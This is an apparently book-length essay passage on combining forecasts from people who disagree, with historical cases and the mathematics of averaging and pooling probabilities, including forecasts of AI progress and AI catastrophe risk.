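The 49-foot figure was one agency's central estimate, not a compromise between rival camps. In *Who Decides?*, Roger Pielke Jr. (1999) found that some people had misread the two numbers as the limits of what could happen, or 49 feet as a maximum. Each number was a single estimate for one weather scenario, with its own margin of error.

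Nate Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, put that margin at about 9 feet either way, based on the agency's past forecasts. The levees could hold back about 51 feet, and Silver estimated a 35% chance that the river would rise above them. The forecasters had avoided stating their uncertainty because they feared the public would lose confidence in them.

If the possible flood heights follow a bell curve centered on 49 feet, a 35% chance of passing 51 feet implies a standard deviation of about 5.2 feet. On that curve, a flood at least as high as the real one had about a 15% chance. The city would have needed levees of about 57.5 feet to cut the risk of flooding to 5%.

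Those figures make 49 feet look like a reasonable forecast, and it may even have been the best single number for minimizing the average error. But the levees would have held back a flood of 45 or 50 feet and not one of 52. People in Grand Forks needed to know the chance that the river would pass 51 feet, which the central estimate didn't include.

Planning for the middle estimate was no worse than planning for the lowest, since lower levees would also have failed. But the river still rose about three feet above the defences the city had paid for. If the forecast had included a 35% chance of disaster, people might have built higher, bought flood insurance or moved their belongings earlier, even with the same central estimate.

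### Fermi's ten percent

Physicists had a similar argument in 1939 about a danger they thought much less likely. They had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released two or more neutrons, those neutrons could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might power a bomb.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard took the idea of a chain reaction to Isidor Rabi, who took it to Enrico Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled the exchange long afterwards, so the wording and the number may not be exact.

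Rabi's objection is right whatever Fermi said. If a danger has a 10% chance, a precaution that would fully prevent it is worth taking whenever the loss from the danger would be more than ten times the loss from taking the precaution. People who plan only for the most probable outcome ignore that 10% chance.

Fermi wasn't splitting the difference, though. Splitting the difference between "it will happen" and "it won't" would have meant saying 50%, and taking the danger more seriously than he reportedly did. The story is a good warning against neglecting an unlikely outcome, but it doesn't support the idea that middle estimates are too timid or vague.

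Fermi did not ignore the possibility. In a recollection held by the American Institute of Physics, his young collaborator Herbert Anderson says that the first thing Fermi did on returning to Columbia University was fetch him and start writing the necessary experiments on a blackboard. *The Genesis of the Nuclear Energy Project*, which seems to be Fermi's own account, describes physicists discussing nuclear power at a conference in "semi-jocular earnest". According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, Fermi told US Navy representatives in March 1939 that uranium might produce either a controllable reaction or an explosive one, but that the data might not yet be good enough for accurate predictions.

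Fermi and Szilard mainly disagreed about what caution required. Szilard later said that Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself thought it was conservative to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Two people can disagree about this while giving the same probability. Experiments were inexpensive and could settle the question, so they were worth doing whether the probability was 10% or 50%.

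Fermi went on to build the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, according to a plaque quoted in Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*. This outcome favours an estimate of 50% over Fermi's 10%, because 50% is five times the probability he gave to what happened. It doesn't prove that 10% was a bad estimate, since things with a 10% chance do happen.

### A disc in two formats

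In the mid-2000s film studios chose between two successors to the DVD, Blu-ray, backed by Sony, and HD DVD, backed by Toshiba. Most players could read only one format. Both formats benefited from increasing returns, since a player is worth more when more films are available for it, so one was likely to drive out the other.

In January 2007, Warner Bros. announced a disc with HD DVD on one side and Blu-ray on the other (*Warner Home Video Announces Creation Of Total Hi Def Disc*, 2007). A few days earlier, Warner's chief, Barry Meyer, had explained that the plan was based on neither format being a clear winner, and he didn't expect one for some time (The Register, *Studio to end Blu-ray, HD DVD war with dual-format disc*, 2007). High-Def Digest (2007) reported that the first discs would arrive in the second half of the year, though Warner hadn't announced any titles or prices.

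They never went on sale. On 4 January 2008, Warner Bros. (2008) announced that it would release its high-definition films only on Blu-ray from later that year, and Toshiba abandoned HD DVD the following month.

The disc was designed to work in both possible futures, like the portfolio of a government that prepares for both an early and a late arrival, so it doesn't count as a failed midpoint. A midpoint would have been a disc that combined some features of each format and that neither kind of player could read.

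The dual-format disc was valuable only while people were unsure which format would win. Suppose someone buys a film before choosing a player, and the film is worth $25 to them if it works on the player they end up with and nothing otherwise. If the formats have equal chances, a disc in one format is worth $12.50, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to $12.50 more for a disc that works in both. If Blu-ray has a 95% chance of winning, a Blu-ray disc is worth $23.75 and the second format adds only $1.25. Once Blu-ray has won, the second format adds nothing, but the studio still has to pay to make it.

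Meyer had expected the uncertainty to last, but it ended in about thirteen months, partly because Warner chose Blu-ray. In World Screen's *Warner Bros. Takes Blu-ray Route*, Meyer explained that the studios could miss their opportunity if the confusion continued. Warner was large enough that its prediction of which format would win also affected the outcome. Two-format discs might have prolonged the contest by letting buyers of both kinds of player put off the decision.

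In hindsight, Warner would have done better to back Blu-ray in January 2007. Backing HD DVD would have filled shops with discs in a failing format, which was probably worse than abandoning the two-format disc before launch. The outcome of the two-format disc was therefore between those of the two extremes, and trying it was reasonable while the odds were still unclear.

### The Charney report

Climate scientists have had more success with a middle estimate. In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney advised the US National Academy of Sciences on climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, relied heavily on two sets of computer models, one from Syukuro Manabe's team and one from James Hansen's.

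Charney's group took 2°C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5°C from Hansen's as a realistic upper bound. The midpoint of those bounds is 2.75°C, but the group put the most probable value near 3°C. It also widened the range by 0.5°C at the bottom and 1°C at the top, making it 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The margins were uneven because the group had found no evidence that low or middle clouds, or anything else, would cancel much of the warming, but was unsure about the effects of high clouds.

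In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, also gave a best estimate of 3°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. By then scientists had decades of measured warming and much better evidence about ancient climates, so the agreement didn't come only from using the same models again. Nobody has yet observed the full warming from a doubling, so the estimate still hasn't been checked directly against the outcome.

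A midpoint suited this question because both teams were estimating the same physical quantity, and nothing about the physics ruled out a value between theirs. Water vapour, clouds and melting snow each strengthen or weaken the warming by some amount, and a moderate amount is as possible as a large or small one. The pound in 2019, by contrast, would move in opposite directions depending on whether there was a deal.

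The method of averaging didn't matter much, either. In the simplest formula, the climate sensitivity is

S = S₀/(1 − f)

where S₀ is the warming without any feedbacks and f is their combined strength. A modeller could average the two temperatures, 2°C and 3.5°C, and get 2.75°C. Or the modeller could work out the f that each temperature implies, average those, and get about 2.5°C. A quarter of a degree is small beside the uncertainty in the models. With 25 years of compound growth, by contrast, one way of averaging gave an economy more than three times as large as the other did.

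Even this midpoint is of limited use for some decisions. The panel's 2021 assessment left up to a 10% chance that the sensitivity lies outside 2°C to 5°C. Anyone worried about Weitzman's catastrophes needs to know how much of that chance is above 5°C, which can't be worked out from a best estimate of 3°C.

### Choosing cases in hindsight

People retell these stories because they are memorable, so we can't learn how often middle estimates fail by counting them. Suppose forecasters have disagreed 1,000 times, and the midpoint failed badly in 50 of those cases. If writers retell half of the failures and 1% of the rest, readers will encounter 25 failures and roughly 10 successes. About 70% of the cases they know will be failures, although the true rate is 5%. Someone who collected only successes, such as the Charney report, could just as easily give the opposite impression.

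Hindsight also makes the test unfair. Once the outcome is known, one side usually turns out to have been nearly right, and a midpoint can't beat a forecast that was exactly right. A fairer test is to compare the midpoint with other rules people could have used at the time. With Debby, the obvious alternative was to trust the model with the best recent record. The forecasters began by doing more or less that, and it led them to forecast a track towards Texas.

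Some of the problems were visible in advance. Grand Forks knew the height of its levees, and the Bank knew that its exchange rate and its trade assumption didn't match. But nobody in January 2007 could have been sure that the format war would end so soon. If it had lasted five more years, people might now call the two-format disc a clever compromise.

To measure how often the middle estimate fails, researchers need a list of disagreements compiled before the results were known. Hurricane forecasting comes close to providing one, because the National Hurricane Center scores every official forecast it makes. In 2012 it scored 232 three-day forecasts for the Atlantic. The four for Tropical Storm Debby raised the year's average error from about 109 miles to 116, which was still a record low for three-day forecasts at the time.

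Cangialosi and Franklin also compared the accuracy of a simple average of the leading models with that of each model in the average. The table gives average errors in 2012 for the same set of forecasts.

| Forecast | Error at 3 days (miles) | Error at 5 days (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 109 | 244 |
| American global model (GFS) | 110 | 241 |
| European model | 132 | 229 |
| Hurricane model HWRF | 150 | 299 |
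| British model | 159 | 289 |
| Hurricane model GFDL | 163 | 379 |

In the season when the models' forecasts for Debby split, the average narrowly beat every model in it at three days. At five days it lost to the two best models and beat the other three. A forecaster who didn't know in advance which model would do best that year would have done well to use the average at either range.

This is still only one kind of forecast, for a physical system that scientists understand well and see many times a year. There is rarely such a record for disputes about new technologies, because each technology arrives once and the people who disagree about it seldom write down forecasts precise enough to score.

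## Why averaging estimates reduces error

The average of the hurricane models did well in 2012 because the models often missed in different directions, and opposite errors cancel. The same can happen with human guesses. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes how Jack Soll, a professor at Duke, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. Their answers range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, and the correct answer is $69. Getting that close probably took some luck. The better evidence is that the error shrinks as Soll combines more guesses. A single guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30.

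### The error identity

A little algebra shows how much error averaging removes. Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is y. Call one person's estimate x and the average of everyone's estimates m. That person's error is the error of the average plus the person's own distance from the average:

x − y = (m − y) + (x − m)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − y)² = (m − y)² + (x − m)² + 2(m − y)(x − m)

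Now average each term over all the people. The term (m − y)² is the same for everyone, so it stays as it is. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the estimates. The last term disappears, because distances from an average always add up to zero. Moving the variance to the other side leaves

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasting by groups of AI agents, calls this the ambiguity decomposition and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for weighted averages, as long as every term uses the same weights.

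Here it is for two pairs of estimates when the truth is 100.

| Estimates | Average estimate | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 130 | 105 | 650 | 625 | 25 |
| 110 and 130 | 120 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees nothing more. An individual estimate may still beat the average, as 110 beats 120 here. The identity would also hold if the forecasters knew nothing and picked their numbers at random.

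Disagreement makes a crowd more accurate only if the people who disagree are about as accurate as everyone else. People sometimes overlook this condition because the variance has a minus sign in front of it, but changing an estimate changes the average squared error too. If the person who said 80 says 20 instead, the variance rises from 625 to 3,025, and the squared error of the average also rises, from 25 to 625. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to Page's use of the identity, with an example in which diversity a little more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

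### Bracketing

*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) defines two estimates as bracketing the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. If the truth is 100, estimates of 80 and 130 bracket it. They miss by 25 on average, but their average, 105, misses by only 5. Estimates of 110 and 130 are both too high. They miss by 20 on average, and their average, 120, also misses by 20.

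For two estimates and ordinary (unsquared) error, averaging reduces the expected error, compared with picking one at random, by the smaller of the two errors if the estimates bracket the truth and by zero if they don't. Averaging is therefore never worse than picking at random, and it can beat picking the better forecaster. Suppose a listener gets the 80-and-130 pair half the time and the 110-and-130 pair the other half. The mean error is 12.5 from averaging, 22.5 from picking at random, and 15 from always picking the better forecaster.

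If people are equally likely to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, half of all pairs of guesses will bracket the truth, with one guess on each side of it. Bracketing is much less common when the same person guesses twice. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports two experiments in which a person's two guesses bracketed the truth 21% and 18% of the time. When people made their second guess from the perspective of someone they disagreed with, the rates rose to 36% and 42%. Yet in the first experiment, the extra bracketing brought no overall gain in accuracy from averaging. One likely reason is that guesses from an unfamiliar perspective were also further off.

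### Why people undervalue averaging

Larrick and Soll suspected that many people wrongly think the average of two judges' estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. In their experiments, this mistake was common whether participants reasoned from summary data, from particular estimates or in the abstract. Participants made it less often when the estimates bracketed the truth more often, and when the researchers made the bracketing easier to see. In a fourth experiment, Larrick and Soll traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of thumb and partly to trouble working through the possible cases. They add that people may get few chances to learn better, since someone who follows one adviser, for example, has little reason to work out later how the average of two would have done.

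People treat other people's estimates differently from their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when they revised their own, even though they received identical feedback about accuracy. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that participants missed, on average, 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from advice, because they trusted their own judgement more than the adviser's without good reason. If forecasts about AI work the same way, an undecided listener will tend to average the two camps, while members of each camp will give the other too little weight.

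People also distrust the disagreement that makes averaging useful. Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei asked participants to imagine owning a retail company and having four consultants predict its value. Participants who saw only the consultants' fields of expertise preferred a varied group. Those who saw only the predictions trusted consultants more when their answers were similar. But four consultants with the same training may agree because they all make the same mistake. Participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, which is reasonable only if the extra members don't just repeat the others' errors.

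### What the identity leaves out

The average of two forecasts can have a smaller squared error than the forecasts do on average, and still be an impossible outcome. Suppose one forecaster says a technology will arrive in year 3, another says year 23, and one of them is right. The midpoint, year 13, has a squared error of 100, half the forecasters' average of 200, even though both had ruled that year out.

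The identity applies to squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes an extension to a wider family of scoring rules, including a logarithmic one that forecasting contests often use. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average estimate is never greater than the average loss of the individual estimates under any convex loss function. This guarantee can fail when the loss depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose one engineer forecasts a flood of 45 feet, another forecasts 56, and the river rises to 54. Their average forecast of 50.5 feet misses by 3.5 feet, while the engineers miss by 5.5 feet on average. But a levee built to 50.5 feet would fail, while one built to 56 feet would hold.

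Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose everyone's estimate contains the same bias b, plus a personal error with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the expected squared error of an average of n people is

b² + σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging more people's estimates reduces only the term divided by n. In the table, b is 20, σ is 30, and the errors shown are square roots of the expected squared error.

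| People averaged | Independent personal errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 29 | 33 |
| 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 29 |

Averaging the estimates of a hundred people brings the error close to 20, the limit set by the bias, if their errors are independent, but if their errors are correlated, the average is no more accurate than that of two independent people.

One well-known shared bias is the tendency to underestimate large quantities. *Crowd control* describes methods that correct for this by shifting a group's median upwards. Such a correction requires evidence that the group has erred in one direction in the past, and this evidence has started to become available for AI.

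### How group forecasts of AI have done

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

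Combining forecasts helped. The group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. They did slightly better than a rule that always forecast no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and they didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule. (Both rules had an advantage, because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.)

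On AI, however, both groups made the same kind of mistake. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

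Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The average of those medians, $4.00, misses by $3.50, so averaging did not reduce the error below the two groups' average error, which was also $3.50. A forecaster who tried to correct the AI errors by expecting faster progress in every technology would have made the hydrogen forecast worse.

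The research group Epoch AI reviewed a set of shorter-term forecasts, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half of the 421 expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
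| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These medians were much better, though some were too high and others too low. The revenue forecast was the worst of the low ones, and is an example of how a crowd can come to share an error. The organisers gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct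 starting point. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Another 421 people with the same starting figure and similar expectations of growth would have made much the same forecast.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts have been too slow on several measures. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On a software test, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. AI nearly reached that level before the survey had closed. METR's published result was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd also reports that superforecasters expected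 OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rate to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd was also on the panel and made a similar mistake by splitting the difference. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether AI progress would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend.

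Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and raised this to about 75% in July. Averaging that scenario with a cautious panel's forecasts would therefore have cancelled some of the error. But an average can't reach the true value when the forecasts are all too high or all too low. Both the scenario and Epoch AI's forecasters were too high on SWE-Bench Verified. Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue, which it put at a rate of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

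### One surprise and a run of errors

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven problems the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

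Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given such an event only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

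Even if the solution holds up, it doesn't show that 60% was wrong. If someone gives many events a 60% chance, about six in ten should happen, and this could be one of those. The event is moderate evidence in favour of the more confident experts. Someone who said 81% gave it 2.7 times the probability that someone who said 30% did, so a listener who had trusted the two equally should now give the more confident one 73% of the weight.

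The event's early date is more surprising than the event itself. If the yearly chance was constant, 60% over 15 years means about 6% a year, and only 6% or 7% by September 2026. The experts may well have expected the chance to rise over time, which would make the early date even more surprising. But events with a 7% chance do happen, so the early date alone is weak evidence against the panel.

Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether the errors are independent. If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They clearly weren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores. In the extreme case, one hidden cause would determine all four results, and the four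 misses might count as only one error. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

The later misses are harder to explain that way, because they came in different years and on different measures, after forecasters had had a chance to learn from the earlier ones. Todd also identifies two mistakes behind his own slow forecasts. He gave too little weight to the faster trend, and he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it represented about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If other forecasters reasoned the same way, they would have shared his bias and all been too low.

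But the tally probably exaggerates this bias. Events can prove a forecast for 2030 too low before then, but can't prove it too high until 2030, so scoring forecasts early catches more of those that were too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. Epoch AI avoided this problem by waiting until the end of the year to do its review, and the errors it found were more mixed.

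### When to average estimates

Averaging makes sense only if everyone is estimating the same quantity, as the Charney report's climate modellers were. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 and Ord's was 2038, but they were for different milestones, so the average, 2034, isn't an estimate of when either will happen.

The errors must also be at least partly independent, which depends more on where the estimates came from than on how many there are. Averaging three estimates based on different data may reduce error more than averaging 400 that started from the same revenue figure. Independence also makes it more likely that some estimates will be too high and others too low. Nobody can check this before the outcome is known, but the forecasters' past errors offer some evidence. For example, a reader could reasonably average the *AI 2027* forecasts of AI progress with those of a panel that expected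 slower progress, because the two have tended to miss in opposite directions. Averaging the forecasts of two panels that both expected slower progress would reduce error much less.

The forecasters' skill also matters. Soll and his colleagues studied a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey of professional economists and found that the average forecast of the ten who had been most accurate over the previous five quarters beat the average of everyone. Wilson (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI forecasters in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In a contest against a team of professional human forecasters, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 0.26 points a question below the humans, practically a tie, while a team of all 274 systems scored about 12 points below.

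Finally, the harm from an error should grow smoothly with its size. A finance ministry that uses growth forecasts to estimate next year's tax revenue can usually borrow a little more if the average is slightly wrong. A city choosing the height of a levee can't rely on even an accurate average in the same way, because water that rises slightly above the levee can cause a serious flood.

Probabilities for a single yes-or-no event can never bracket the outcome. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low. Averaging the probabilities still reduces squared error, but other ways of combining them can give very different answers.

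## Combining probabilities from experts who disagree

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics ended with 0.12%. Several pooling rules can combine these estimates into one probability, and the highest result below is more than 300 times the lowest.

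### Four answers from one pair

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean. Half of 20% plus half of 0.12% is 10.06%.

Another common rule works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. To find the geometric mean of the odds, the listener multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root. That gives 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some writers call this logarithmic pooling.)

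A listener who multiplies the odds but skips the square root gets 0.03%, which is lower than either group's estimate.

The last rule, extremizing, takes a pooled probability p and moves it away from 50%, usually with the formula

t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the probability stays the same. If a is 2.43, a value from real forecasts described below, the arithmetic mean of 10.06% becomes 0.49%.

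This choice could change a decision. Suppose the same two probabilities applied to an accident that would cost $1 trillion, and a $50 billion precaution would fully prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the accident is above 5%.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Expected loss prevented | Buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | $101 billion | Yes |
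| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | $17 billion | No |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized | 0.49% | $4.9 billion | No |
| Product of the odds | 0.03% | $0.3 billion | No |

All four rules treat the two groups equally, so a listener can't choose among them by giving both sides equal weight. Which rule to use depends on why the groups disagree.

### When one expert has the right model

Suppose the listener thinks that one group understands how AI will develop and the other doesn't, and considers each equally likely to be the one that does. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if the worried group is right and 0.12% if the sceptics are right, so the listener's overall estimate has to be the average, 10.06%.

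Someone who used 1.7% in this situation would lose money on average. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event happens, and a judge will announce tomorrow which group has the right model. The ticket will then be worth either $20 or 12 cents. If both groups are equally likely to be right, it is worth $10.06 today. Someone who sells it for $1.70 should expect to pay about six times as much to buy it back tomorrow.

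*Average probabilities, not log odds* favors averaging the probabilities when a listener hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. That gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, would give about 3.2%.

The weights don't have to be equal. To get 1.7% from a weighted average of 20% and 0.12%, the listener would have to give the worried group only an 8% chance of being right. That may be a reasonable opinion, but getting 1.7% by taking a square root doesn't justify it.

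The geometric mean of the odds is also much more sensitive to tiny probabilities than the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics had said 0.00012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. A single extreme forecast can distort either mean. In a group of ten, one alarmist who says 50% keeps the arithmetic mean at 5% or more, however accurate the other nine are, and one person who says 0% forces the geometric mean to zero.

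### When experts hold different evidence

Suppose each expert has the right model but has seen only part of the evidence. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argued in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that the average of their forecasts is usually too close to 50%.

Random error near the ends of the scale is one reason the mean of several forecasts can be too moderate. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by as much as 99, so errors pull the mean down. The median avoids this problem if forecasts are too high as often as they are too low.

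Their other reason also applies to the median. A forecaster who knows she is missing information sensibly moves her forecast toward 50%, and says 60% when her own evidence points more strongly to yes. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%. In their model, this caution multiplies each forecaster's log odds (the logarithm of the odds) by some number c below 1. Setting a to 1/c in the extremizing formula reverses the effect.

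Baron and colleagues tested the formula on the first year of a forecasting tournament, in which 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise. Error here is a squared-error score, so lower is better.

| Self-rated expertise | Pooled by | Best value of a | Error before extremizing | Error after |
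|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. Medians needed less extremizing than means, and forecasts from the more expert group, who presumably felt they were missing less information, needed less than those from the less expert group. After extremizing, the less expert group's mean was the most accurate of the four. But the researchers chose each value of a to fit the same questions they scored, which makes the results look better than they should. They also mention later data in which the best a was below 1, presumably because those forecasters had been far too confident.

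In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a similar rule on log odds, with one adjustable number. It beat several widely used rules at combining forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that somebody has to choose that number. A value that suited questions about elections and resignations could be badly wrong for a question about human extinction, where there are no past answers to fit it to.

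Extremizing has some general theoretical support, but it isn't guaranteed to help. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, within its model, that a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt in all but trivial cases.

### Extremizing from the base rate

Fifty per cent may also be the wrong reference point for extremizing. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* to argue that extremizing should move forecasts away from the base rate, the probability everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence.

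They explain that averages are too timid because each forecast already includes the base rate, so averaging two forecasts counts it twice. In one of their models, two bankers want to know whether a new borrower will default, and both start out thinking that any default rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each banker has seen two past borrowers, both of whom defaulted, so each should forecast a 75% chance of default. But someone who knew about all four defaults should forecast 83%, which is further from the 50% base rate than the bankers' average of 75%.

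But if both bankers had seen the same two borrowers, the right answer would be 75%. The listener hears 75% twice in either case, and can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the bankers have two pieces of evidence between them or four.

For log odds the correction is simple. If two experts start from the same base rate, and their evidence is independent once we know whether the event happens, then

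combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) / base-rate odds

Applied to 20% and 0.12%, it gives almost any answer the listener likes.

| Shared base rate | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

If the base rate is 50%, both groups have found evidence against a catastrophe, and their evidence reinforces each other's. If it is 0.1%, the worried group has found strong evidence for a catastrophe, the sceptics have found almost no evidence either way, and the combined probability is higher than either group's. If it is 1.7%, the two groups' evidence cancels out exactly.

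At a base rate of 1%, the combined 2.9% is closer to the base rate than the 10.06% average, so the correct adjustment makes the average less extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing. In the published version of their paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

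The two AI groups probably don't share a base rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within decades unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did. After eight weeks of working together, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. So they shared most of their evidence, and multiplying their odds would count it twice. It is better here to take an arithmetic mean, weighted by how much the listener trusts each group's view of the world.

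### Mixtures and quantile averages

When experts give whole probability distributions, there are two natural ways to average them. The mixture, or linear pool, averages the probabilities they give each outcome. The other method averages their quantiles, such as the value that each expert thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below.

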